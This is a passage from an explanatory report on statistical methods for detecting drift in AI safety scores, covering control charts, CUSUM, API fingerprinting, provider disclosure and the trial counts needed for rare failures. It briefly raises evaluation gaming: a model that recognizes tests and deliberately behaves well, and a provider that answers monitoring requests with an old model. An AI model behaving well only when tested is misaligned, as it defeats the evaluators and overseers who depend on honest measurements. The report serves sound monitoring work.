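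An overall score can miss even a broad shift. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven aspects of alignment with a fully harmful copy of Qwen. Self-interest fell by about 18 points, but the seven-aspect average fell by only 2.6, well within the noise. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) similarly shows that models with the same overall misalignment rate can have different profiles. Kaplan had chosen self-interest for its large effect, so the main study used new stems. Self-interest fell by about 12 points on these, and some shrinkage is normal when a measure is chosen for its large effect.

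Kaplan is the study's only author and decided which answers count as aligned. To check the classifier, Kaplan labeled 20 answers and an AI assistant labeled 60, including those 20. The classifier agreed with their labels on 96% of the answers that took a clear position. The code and labels are public, so other researchers can rerun the analysis, but the study still needs a replication with independently written questions.

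The questions also look like tests. Two language models rated them 6 out of 7, on average, for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. Self-interest stems that looked more like tests drifted no less than the others. This is some reassurance that looking like a test doesn't mask drift when a model isn't trying to hide it, but it is little evidence about a model that recognizes tests and deliberately behaves well.

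In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) applied the same logic with many more comparisons. They made 58 altered copies of each of five open models, with changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Their test sends the single letter "x" and compares the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. They ran it 1,000 times comparing samples from the same original model, and 1,000 times comparing each altered copy with its original. An altered copy differed more from its original than two samples from the original differed from each other 91.5% of the time, against 87.8% for a 100-question algebra test that used thousands of times as many tokens. The method detects changes well, but it does not show whether a change made the model less safe.

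### A null test spread over several days

Kaplan's two samples come from the same session, so anything unusual about that session affects both and cancels out of their difference. The typical difference of 3 points therefore measures only run noise. With 180 prompts, and ignoring the correlation among paraphrases, it implies a σ²e of about 0.03² × 180/2 = 0.08. The test gives no information about σ²o, which testers need to compare March with June. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of the brands that chatbots recommend, acknowledges this limit. Its drift test covered 36 minutes of data, and it claims stability only for that period.

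Chapter 2 of the *NIST/SEMATECH Engineering Statistics Handbook* (Croarkin, 2003) treats repeatability, reproducibility and stability as separate features of a measurement process. One design in the handbook takes several readings a day for several days, then repeats the whole series. In its example, the electrical resistivity of the same object is measured six times a day.

Testers could adapt this design to Kaplan's questions as follows:

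1. Keep the model's weights, the engine version and all settings fixed. Choose ten test days spread over two months, so that a fault lasting a week cannot cover all of them.
2. On each day, start a new server and have the model answer every prompt twice.
3. On the same days, also test a copy trained on correct advice and one trained on a known dose of harmful advice.
4. After the last day, shuffle all the stored answers and have one classifier label them in a single session, without the dates.
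5. Apply the lag method to the overall scores. Any extra variance between days estimates σ²o + σ²io/n, where n is the number of prompts.

If the occasion effect had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two samples would typically differ by 3.0 points if taken on the same day and 3.7 if taken on different days. Ten days of data would be enough to estimate such a small increase only roughly, but they would show whether day-to-day variation is closer to one point or to ten.

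Because this design uses a new server every day, it cannot separate the effect of the date from the effect of the server. To separate them, testers can keep one server running throughout and also start a new one each day. Apart from run noise, differences between the two servers' results on the same day come from the server. Users of a commercial service cannot choose their server, so for them both effects are part of occasion variance.

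Testers also cannot be sure that the provider left the model unchanged for two months. Testing an open model on the same days helps them notice changes in their own prompts, software or classifier, but not at the provider. If a service reveals token probabilities, they can use the method of Chauvin and colleagues to check cheaply for a lasting change. But they should not use it to discard every unusual day, because temporary disturbances are part of the variation they are trying to measure.

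Evaluators can retest the copies changed by known amounts to check whether the test stays equally sensitive. If the harmful copy scores 30 points below the copy trained on correct advice one week and only 10 points below it a month later, something in the test has changed, because the weights of both copies are the same.

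## Monitoring many occasions and finding out what changed

Comparing March with June takes one decision, but a team that repeats the test every week makes at least 52 decisions a year, and more if it checks each hazard category separately. Suppose the test covers 12 categories and the team checks each one for a change every week at the 5% level. That makes 12 × 52 = 624 comparisons a year, so an unchanged model would set off about 31 false alarms. If the categories vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in any one week is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. If a bad day lowers all the categories together, the false alarms occur in fewer weeks, but the expected yearly total is still about 31.

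### Control charts

Factories use *control charts* to detect when a machine has gone out of adjustment, and testers can use them for safety scores. Testers first run the test on several occasions while the model stays unchanged, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They then plot each new score against two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the mean. In the invented 200-item test, scores from different days have a standard deviation of 1.9 points. With a baseline of 94%, the limits are 88.2% and 99.8%, and an unchanged model's weekly score crosses one of them about once in seven years.

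As with the minimum detectable change, the standard deviation has to come from scores on different days. Limits based on the 1.6 points between reruns on a single afternoon would produce five times as many false alarms. Extra runs make this mistake worse, because with 20 runs per item, reruns on the same day vary by only 0.35 points, while scores from different days still vary by 1.15. Limits set from the smaller figure would raise a false alarm in more than a third of weeks.

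With 12 categories, the limits have to be wider. The simplest method is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 624 comparisons, this puts the limits at 3.9 standard deviations and keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to at most 5%. The drawback is low sensitivity. If the 200 items are split evenly, each category has about 17 items and its score has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so the score would have to fall by more than 22 points to set off an alarm.

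Testers can instead ask first whether the whole pattern has changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, did this in a fairness audit, not a safety one. Language models played a venture capital investor and decided how much to invest in a startup whose founders differed only in name and university. On September 14, 2025, and again exactly a year later, Facchini sent the same prompts to the same dated version of GPT-4.1, making 5,400 calls each time. A joint test of nine effects, such as the advantage of an elite university, showed that the pattern had changed (p = 0.005). None of the nine changes was significant on its own after a correction slightly less strict than Bonferroni's, so Facchini could not identify which effects had changed.

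Another way to combine many weak results is Fisher's method, which Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, apply to features of generated text. With k independent tests, the statistic is

Ψ = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

and, if nothing has changed, it follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. If all 12 categories have fallen with a p-value of 0.10, none is significant alone, but Ψ is 55.3 and the combined p-value is 0.0003. The catch is that the tests have to be independent. Categories tested on the same day share that day's occasion effect, so 12 small drops may be one bad day counted 12 times. Testers can allow for this by calculating Ψ for the baseline occasions and seeing how much it varies when the model has not changed.

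### Adding up small drops

A control chart is slow to detect small lasting changes because it checks each week's score separately. If the true score of the invented test drops permanently from 94% to 91%, a weekly score falls below the alarm limit of 88.2% only 7.5% of the time, so the first alarm comes after 13 weeks on average.

A *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the shortfalls from week to week:

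sum this week = max(0, sum last week + baseline − allowance − score)

The sum starts at zero, and the testers raise an alarm when it exceeds a limit. The allowance is usually half the drop they want to detect. For a three-point drop from 94%, the allowance is 1.5 points, so only scores below 92.5% add to the sum. The table shows a short run in which the limit is six points and the true score drops to 91% after week 3.

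| Week | Score | 92.5 − score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | −2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 92.0% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 95.0% | −2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 91.0% | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 92.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 89.5% | +3.0 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 90.5% | +2.0 | 7.0 |

The alarm comes in week 7, although every score is inside the control limits. The sum was last at zero in week 3, which suggests that the drop began around then. With these settings, the test detects a lasting three-point drop after about five weeks on average and raises a false alarm about once in 12 years. To detect rises as well, testers keep a second sum with the signs reversed.

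The method also accumulates any error in the baseline. A baseline averaged over ten occasions has a standard error of 0.6 points. If it is too high by that amount, an unchanged model sets off a false alarm about once every two years instead of once every 12 years.

Once a series is complete, testers can use a *change-point test* to find the most likely date of a change. For every possible date, they take the difference between the average scores before and after, divide it by its standard error, and keep the date with the largest result. The usual threshold of 1.96 is too low because they have picked the largest of many results. For a year of weekly scores, the right threshold is about 2.9. They can find this threshold by shuffling the scores many times and repeating the search each time. If they know the date beforehand, for example from a release note, they can skip the search and use 1.96.

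### When neighboring weeks are alike

These false-alarm rates assume that each week's score is independent of the others. A fault that lasts three weeks breaks this assumption by lowering three scores in a row, which quickly pushes a cumulative sum to its limit.

Correlation can also distort the limits. A common way to set them is to estimate the standard deviation from the differences between consecutive scores. If neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.5, these differences are too small and make the estimate 71% of the true value. Limits meant to be three standard deviations from the mean are then 2.1 away, and an unchanged model crosses them in 3.4% of weeks instead of 0.27%.

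With the same correlation, fading over longer gaps, ten weekly scores estimate the baseline about as precisely as four independent ones. The invented test would show little of this correlation with one run per item, because two thirds of its variance is run noise, which is independent from week to week. With many runs per item, most of the remaining variance comes from the occasion, so teams that average many runs have the most reason to check for correlation. When they shuffle scores for a change-point test, they should do so in blocks of several neighboring weeks.

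### Steps, trends and episodes

An alarm does not show whether the score dropped once, is still falling or will recover by itself. The largest published series relevant to this question covers politics rather than safety. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 573 questions and combined them with 22 prompt variations to make more than 12,000 queries. They put these to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They found both gradual and abrupt changes, which were often mild but persisted across questions. Announced updates explained some of the abrupt changes, but others had no known cause.

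Cen and colleagues separated questions whose answers should depend on election news from those whose answers should not. If only the answers to the first group change, the news is a likely explanation. A change in answers to the second group suggests that the model changed. Safety testers can divide their questions the same way when they test chatbots that search the web.

Nogueira and colleagues (2026) questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. According to Vasilyev's summary, the chatbots' political answers moved slightly to the right, often when a new version came out, and they hedged more over time. A drift that coincides with releases may be a series of small steps, and one model name can cover many releases. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months.

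Whether a score fell in a single step or declined steadily affects what testers do next. A step has a date, so they can ask the provider what happened that week. If they fit a straight line through a single step, they will forecast a further decline that the data don't support. But telling the two apart takes a lot of data. In the invented test, a three-point step and a steady three-point decline differ in shape by only about 2.8 standard errors after a year of weekly tests.

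Testers can distinguish a step from a passing episode mainly by waiting. Two of the three service changes in Vasilyev's data ended within about a week, but the Anthropic bug described in the first section lasted a month, so a low score that has persisted for two weeks could still be either a step or an episode.

### Testing whether the system changed at all

Weekly safety scores are expensive and noisy. Jacob Phillips's DailyBench ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A cheaper approach is to look for any change in the system, without scoring answers for safety.

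#### Token probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues used their test of token probabilities after the letter "x", described earlier, to monitor 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider). They sent a request every hour for more than four months and repeatedly compared 24 consecutive responses with the next 24. They flagged a change when the average difference in log-probability was more than 12 standard deviations above its recent mean and greater than 1.0. A difference of 1.0 means a token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7.

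This rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of them. These models made up most of the sample, but that explains only part of the difference. OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which mainly serve closed models, had three suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years of monitoring. The other providers had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, about four times the rate.

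Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not answer and two declined to give details. The count probably misses many small changes, because the researchers set much stricter thresholds for the live services than in the laboratory to avoid false alarms at noisy endpoints.

#### Tests that need only text

Many services do not reveal token probabilities, but *model equality testing*, which Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed in 2025, needs only the text of the answers. In the version that Chauvin and colleagues tested, the model answers 25 prompts several times each, with 50 tokens per answer. The test compares two answers by counting the positions at which their tokens differ. If answers from one date resemble each other more than they resemble answers from another date, the model has probably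 changed.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheaper method that also needs only text. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, rounding errors make the model sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then picks the same token every time. To find border inputs, they send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They sample up to five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every later check.

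With only three samples, all three match a quarter of the time even when a tie is intact, which would look like a broken tie. The 2026 study therefore averaged over the prompts and flagged a change only if the difference from the reference stayed small for at least four days and then large for at least four. In 23 days of daily checks at 53 endpoints, it flagged eight changes. The provider's changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

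The table compares the three methods. The detection score is the chance that an altered copy of a model looks more different from the original than a second sample from the original does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score for border inputs comes from a later benchmark with more models.

| Method | What testers need | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
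| Token probabilities | Probabilities, which 23% of working endpoints on OpenRouter returned | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | The first word of each answer and at least one tied prompt, which existed at 73–78% of endpoints | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

In the later benchmark, model equality testing reached 0.88 at temperature zero, at a cost of $67 a year.

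Text-distribution tests compare the style of many longer texts. Dima and colleagues had five older OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They compared the models on each feature using the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The features distinguished the models, but different models usually differ more than two versions of the same model. A shift in one of these features, such as towards more positive language, gives testers a hint about what to examine, which the probabilities after "x" do not.

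#### Why a detected change may not matter for safety

All of these tests can flag changes that don't affect safety. New hardware or a faster arithmetic routine can shift token probabilities without making the model more likely to help build a weapon. At one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues flagged, the text of the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text.

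A safety change can also occur without changing the fingerprint. If a provider removes a content filter that blocks questions about explosives, the model's response to the letter "x" stays the same. A provider could recognize the monitoring requests and keep answering them with the old model. These tests are therefore best used to decide when to do extra runs of the full safety evaluation, beyond those already scheduled.

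### Finding the cause

When a team's cumulative sum raises an alarm, as in the example above, the following checks separate the possible causes. The team can do all but the first in a day or two if it has kept its records.

1. *Confirm the drop on a new occasion.* The team repeats the test at least a week or two later and estimates the size of the drop from the new scores only, to avoid regression to the mean. If the score is back to normal, the alarm came from chance or a passing state. If it is still low, a lasting change is more likely, though a long fault remains possible.
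2. *Rescore the old answers.* The current judge labels stored answers from the baseline, as described earlier. If it is now stricter with those too, the judge explains some or all of the drop.
3. *Rerun a frozen reference model.* This is an open model that the team runs itself with the same weights, engine and settings as during the baseline. It goes through the whole pipeline again, so it also reveals faults that rescoring cannot, such as an altered template or a time limit that cuts answers short. If its score has fallen too, the pipeline is the likely cause.
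4. *Check the fingerprint.* A change in token probabilities or border inputs around the time of the drop is evidence that the provider changed the model or the way it serves it.
5. *Compare the items.* The team reruns the items whose labels changed, several times each, together with a random sample of the others. If the model now complies every time with questions about one drug, the cause is probably a narrow change in training or a filter. If many items have each become slightly less likely to end in a refusal, a general change is more plausible.

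The team should run the reference model several times on each date. With one run per item on each date, and the same run noise as in the invented test, the standard error of the model's change in score is 2.2 points, so a steady score would prove little. Ten runs per item on each date reduce the standard error to 0.7 points. Even then, the team should not simply subtract one model's change from the other's, because template effects differ between models.

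Weekly scores can rarely date a small drop to within a few weeks, but an hourly fingerprint can date it to within about a day by detecting a change in token probabilities. The team can then compare the scores before and after that date using the ordinary threshold of 1.96, because it did not choose the date by looking at the scores.

If the team confirms the drop and the pipeline is sound but the fingerprint has not changed, the cause may be something the fingerprint does not cover, such as a filter or a hidden instruction that applies only to certain topics. A changed fingerprint with a steady score shows that the system has changed, but not that it is still as safe. In that case, the team should run an equivalence test, try topics that its regular test leaves out, and check the old baseline before reusing it.

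### What providers disclose

The quickest way to find the cause would be to ask the provider. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host other companies' models. Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but fewer than half document changes in the behavior of existing versions, and only two flag changes relevant to safety. Of the seven companies that offer both an API and a chatbot, none discloses which dated model version its chatbot uses.

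None of the nine lets an outsider verify that the model behind an API response is the one in the published safety evaluation. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives detailed safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not identify the dated version that produced them. Anthropic comes closest by naming the exact version it evaluated, but nobody outside the company can check that it serves the same one. A better link is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so testers can later confirm that they are using the same files.

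These findings describe what companies publish, not how often they change their models. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. Outside testing can also face legal limits, since six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring companies to log every change to a component such as a filter, a hidden instruction or the routing. These logs would help most with attribution, because such changes are the hardest to identify from scores.

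### How long a result stays valid

New York City requires employers to have an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and accepts the result for up to a year. Facchini argues that such results can become outdated much sooner. A year after the September 2025 audit, two of its four models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. OpenAI will shut down the fourth, GPT-4.1, in January 2027. The providers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice, the provider had promised six months and gave three.

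The evidence that GPT-4.1 itself changed is weaker than the evidence that models disappear. A repeat in October 2026 closely matched the September 2026 results, so the newer behavior was stable for five weeks. But the 2025 audit ran on a single day and was not repeated, so a temporary state on that day could have produced the difference. The joint test also relies on an approximation that tends to make p-values too small when there are few independent groups, here 36 founder names. The 2025 records omit the model version that the service reported.

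The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 tests of models from five providers. But a fixed interval between audits would not suit either GPT-4.1 or Claude Fable 5.1. With GPT-4.1, these founders' advantage shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations in a year, though the change was not significant by the stricter test. With Claude Fable 5.1, it grew significantly, from 0.71 to 0.88, in only five weeks.

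Facchini therefore recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes. This works only if auditors learn of the changes, and they often could not do so from the changelogs that Abraham and Bucknall examined. Fingerprints could fill part of the gap at little cost. Chauvin and colleagues measured 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, which would trigger about one extra audit a year for a typical endpoint. Auditors would still need regularly scheduled audits to catch changes that fingerprints miss.

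There is no agreed standard for monitoring AI systems over many occasions or finding out what changed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops with government and outside experts and a review of 87 papers. The gaps it lists include trusted guidelines for monitoring, ways to set baselines and thresholds, and channels for sharing information between companies. It also lists practical barriers, including the difficulty of detecting drift, the effort of tracking a system over a long period, and logs scattered across many servers. One participant called recording uncertainty in monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The report gathers opinions and does not test any method, and it leaves open how often to monitor and what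 should trigger a new evaluation.

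## How many items, runs, judges and occasions a stable score needs

Testers who know the variance components of their test can calculate how precise another design would be before running it. The most useful figure is the minimum detectable change, because they can compare it with the smallest drop in score they would act on.

### Runs, items or dates

The invented 200-item test has variance components of 0.0001 for occasions, 0.004 for item×occasion and 0.05 for runs. Suppose testers give it to a model on k dates before a possible change and on k dates after it, with nr runs per item each time. The average score on each side then has a variance of

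(σ²o + σ²io/ni + σ²e/(ni·nr)) / k

and the minimum detectable change at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √2 times the square root of this. With one date and one run per item, it is

1.96 × √2 × √(0.0001 + 0.00002 + 0.00025) = 5.3 points

Five runs per item shrink only the last term:

1.96 × √2 × √(0.0001 + 0.00002 + 0.00005) = 3.6 points

With unlimited runs the last term disappears, but the other two stay:

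1.96 × √2 × √(0.0001 + 0.00002) = 3.0 points

This is a floor. If testers need to detect a two-point drop, no number of runs on a single date per side will be enough. Four dates with one run each divide all three terms by four:

1.96 × √2 × √(0.00037/4) = 2.7 points

That is below the floor, and it takes 800 answers on each side instead of the 1,000 needed for five runs on one date.

The advantage of extra dates depends on the occasion variance. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with σ²o = 0.

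| Design on each side | Answers | Detectable change, σ²o = 0.0001 | Detectable change, σ²o = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 date, 200 items, 1 run | 200 | 5.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 1 date, 200 items, 4 runs | 800 | 3.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 1 date, 800 items, 1 run | 800 | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 4 dates, 200 items, 1 run | 800 | 2.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 1 date, 200 items, 5 runs | 1,000 | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
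| 1 date, 200 items, unlimited runs | no limit | 3.0 points | 1.2 points |

Without an occasion effect, testing on four dates is barely better than doing four runs in one afternoon, so testers can finish in a day. The remaining gap comes from the item×occasion variance. If that were also zero, both designs would detect a change of 2.2 points.

The 800-item design does about as well as four runs of 200 items, and it covers more kinds of request. Good new items are therefore a better use of money than repeated runs, if the testers add them before the first test date.

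Testing on more dates helps only if the conditions on those dates are independent. If a fault lasts a week and the testers choose four days in that week, all four scores share one occasion effect, and the smallest detectable change is about 3.6 points instead of 2.7.

A baseline measured on too few dates also limits how small a change later testing can detect. If the testers ran the test on one date in March and on four dates in June, the smallest change they can detect is 4.2 points. Adding more dates in June can never bring this below 3.8 points, because the error in the single March score remains. It is therefore better to run the test on extra dates before an expected update.

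With these figures, the chance of detecting a true change of the stated size is only about 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop, the invented test needs seven dates on each side with one run per item, or three dates with five runs. The second plan finishes sooner but takes 3,000 answers on each side instead of 1,400.

The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter treats this kind of choice as an optimization, in which testers look for the most precise design that a given budget can buy. For runs and dates, the answer is a standard formula from survey sampling:

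best number of runs per date = √[(cost of a date / cost of a run) × (σ²e/ni) / (σ²o + σ²io/ni)]

The cost of a date covers setting up a session but not generating the answers. If setup costs as much as four runs of all 200 items, the formula gives √(4 × 0.00025/0.00012) = 2.9, or about three runs per date.

A release rule with a fixed threshold needs a different calculation, because the error from the choice of items no longer cancels out. Suppose a model must refuse at least 95% of harmful requests in general, and the testers draw 200 of them at random. For a model exactly at 95%, the standard error of one score is √(0.95 × 0.05/200 + 0.0001) = 1.8 points. A model would have to score about 98% for the testers to be 95% confident that it meets the rule.

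Reliability coefficients do not answer this question. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows that generalizability theory's dependability coefficient for fixed thresholds does not measure the chance of a correct decision, although its name suggests that it does.

### Why published projections recommend different things

Messing projected the precision of the AILuminate safety labels from the 141 stored answers described earlier. Doubling the number of answers would cut the variance of the average safe rate by 38.7% and the standard error by about 22%. Some of the variance, such as the effect of the judging instructions, does not depend on the number of answers, so doubling them does not halve it. Using one judge instead of averaging three would raise the variance by 106%, while five more labels per answer from the same judges would reduce it by less than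 0.1%.

Messing also compared the cost of 360 designs, starting from the usual one with one judge and one wording of the instructions. Using three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats, would cost 120 times as much as the usual one and reduce the error by only a further 3%.

Kishore reached a similar conclusion about repeats using simulated ratings. Increasing the runs from one to five raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, and by the same formula unlimited runs would raise it only to 0.80. Using two wordings with each of two models gives 0.88 with four calls per text instead of five. Kishore chose the variance components for the simulation, so these figures illustrate the method but are not evidence about real judges.

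Both studies repeated the judge's rating of a fixed text, and judges tend to give the same text the same rating. The projections omit the tested model's own randomness, which makes up two thirds of the variance in the invented test. Neither projection therefore justifies running the tested model only once.

The advice to add items also depends on the purpose. Messing wanted a precise average safe rate, so differences between answers counted as error. When testers use the same items to compare two dates, the stable part of those differences cancels out, and more items help mainly by averaging out run noise.

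#### When more items cannot replace a second judge

For ranking models, the number of judges can matter much more than the number of items. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analyzed 350,000 ratings on general quality benchmarks, none of them about safety. Nine language models rated answers from 0 to 5. The answers came from 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt set-ups each. If testers use one judge and keep adding items, the generalizability coefficient approaches

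σ²s / (σ²s + σ²sj)

where σ²s is the variance between systems and σ²sj is the system×judge variance, which arises because some judges favor some systems. Adding items does not reduce σ²sj, so the coefficient cannot rise above this ceiling.

On the MT-Bench questions, the ceiling was 0.60, and reaching a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 items would have taken 25 judges. But the nine judges included an old model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to 0.80 and five judges were enough. The number of judges needed therefore depends heavily on which judges the testers would accept.

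The number of judges needed also depended on the scoring instructions. When Anand replaced a general 0-to-5 scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, that number fell from 18 to 3 on matched material. Better instructions cost almost nothing per call, so testers should try them before paying for a large panel.

Anand and Messing seem to disagree about how many judges are needed when judges choose the better of two answers. Anand found that one judge was enough, with a ceiling of 0.99. In Messing's data on political ideology, using one judge instead of three raised the variance by 101% when judges chose between two answers, but only by 23% when they rated answers from 1 to 5.

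Messing measured how often the judges chose the first answer on average, while Anand measured which systems won more often than others. Messing's average depended heavily on the judge. One judge chose the first answer 5% to 15% of the time, depending on the settings, and another 55% to 71%. A judge's general preference for one position largely cancels out of Anand's ranking, and Anand also averaged over both orders.

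Comparing two dates is closer to Anand's case. The judge's general strictness cancels out, but the effect of a new version's style on the judge's scores does not. Using two or three judges from different companies can reveal this problem, because the same change in style may affect their scores differently.

Adding judges does not reduce errors that all the judges share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error, and much of the rest was common to all the models. Part of this shared error may come from the measure of learning, which is noisy and the same for every model. But combined ratings, for example those requiring a unanimous vote, matched student learning less well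 than single models' ratings did. Testers therefore need some human labels as well as a panel of models.

### Rare failures

When a model almost never fails, the main difficulty is that most tests find no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

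If a model shows no failures in 300 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials.

Two tests in a row with no failures are weak evidence that a model's behavior hasn't changed. If its failure rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5% between them, a second test of 300 trials would still have no failures 22% of the time.

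Detecting a rise takes many more trials than setting an upper limit. For 80% power at the usual 5% level, the number on each date is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in the rate of harmful answers from 0.4% to 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent trials on each date, even though the rate more than doubles. Public benchmarks are much smaller. Kaur estimates that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has a 23% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, and that HarmBench, with 400, has a 19% chance.

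The figure of 4,000 leaves out occasion variance. If the failure rate varied between days with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, power would fall from 80% to about 59%. To restore it, the testers would need about 10,900 trials on each of the two dates, or about 4,800 trials per side in total if they used four independent dates on each side.

#### When trials are not independent

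Suppose the 300 trials are ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and none is a failure. The upper limit on the failure rate depends on how strongly failures cluster within prompts. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each prompt have its own failure rate. A correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same prompt raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.4%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 3.4%. If all ten answers to a prompt always had the same result, the test would amount to 30 trials and the limit would be 9.5%.

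Testers cannot estimate this correlation from a test without failures, so they have to estimate it from a similar test that had some, or report the limit for several plausible values.

Small numbers of failures can also make two set-ups look different when they may not be. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, reports six safety failures in 72 cases with one set-up and one in 72 with another. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from −0.6 to +15.7, so the data do not show that the first set-up is less safe. If the observed rates were the true ones, about 150 cases per set-up would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a sample of 360 cases that people rated, 13 failed, a rate of 3.6% with an interval from 1.9% to 6.1%.

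#### Measuring rare failures with fewer trials

Models fail more often on some kinds of input than on others, so concentrating the sampling on the inputs where they fail most can reduce the number of runs needed. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested this on variations of grade-school mathematics problems and reached the same precision with up to 156 times fewer runs. The largest saving came from one model on one type of problem.

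*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes another way to compare a fine-tuned model with the original. In that study, 2,000 answers per model typically contained no failures, so ordinary sampling could not show which model was safer. The method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the logits, which makes failures common enough to count, and then uses those counts to estimate the rate in the unaltered model. Testers need access to the logits, so they can't use the method on many commercial services.

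Both approaches have a weakness in repeated tests. An update may move the failures to different inputs, so a sampling plan built around the March failures could miss the new ones in June. Testers should keep part of the sample random on every date.

### How uncertain the plan itself is

Every projection assumes that the variance components are correct, but testers usually estimate them from very few judges or dates. The table shows how much this matters if a pilot of the invented test happens to estimate the standard deviation between dates correctly, at 1.9 points. It assumes that the scores are normally distributed.

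| Dates in the pilot | 95% interval for the standard deviation | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 to 12 points | 2.8 to 34 points |
| 10 | 1.3 to 3.5 points | 3.7 to 9.7 points |
| 20 | 1.5 to 2.8 points | 4.1 to 7.8 points |

A pilot on three dates can show that scores vary, but three dates are too few for planning. Even ten leave the minimum detectable change uncertain by a factor of more than two.

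Testers who have no earlier estimate of the standard deviation must also allow for this uncertainty in the comparison. If they calculate the standard deviation only from the four dates before and the four dates after the change, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.45, and the detectable change rises from 2.7 to 3.3 points. With two dates on each side, the multiplier is 4.30 and the detectable change is 8.3 points.

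Three judges are likewise too few to estimate how much judges in general differ in strictness. Testers can avoid this problem by treating the panel as fixed.

A small pilot is better at showing where to spend money than at predicting the final precision. Messing tested a 30-item pilot on the ideology data, which cost $16 compared with $75 for the full study. The pilot ranked the main sources of variance correctly. Its projection of the full study's variance was within 6% for choices between two answers, but 25% too low for ratings. Messing advises treating such projections as accurate to within 20% to 30%. The pilot was a subset of the full data, so a separately collected pilot might do worse.

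Using variance components from another model is riskier still. Messing simulated a low-noise model and a high-noise one, then used each one's components to plan a test of the other. The projected variance was off by at least 55% for one model and 127% for the other. The recommendation about where to put more resources was wrong in only 9% to 13% of cases, which again suggests that the ranking of noise sources carries over better than their size.

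#### Why no fixed number works

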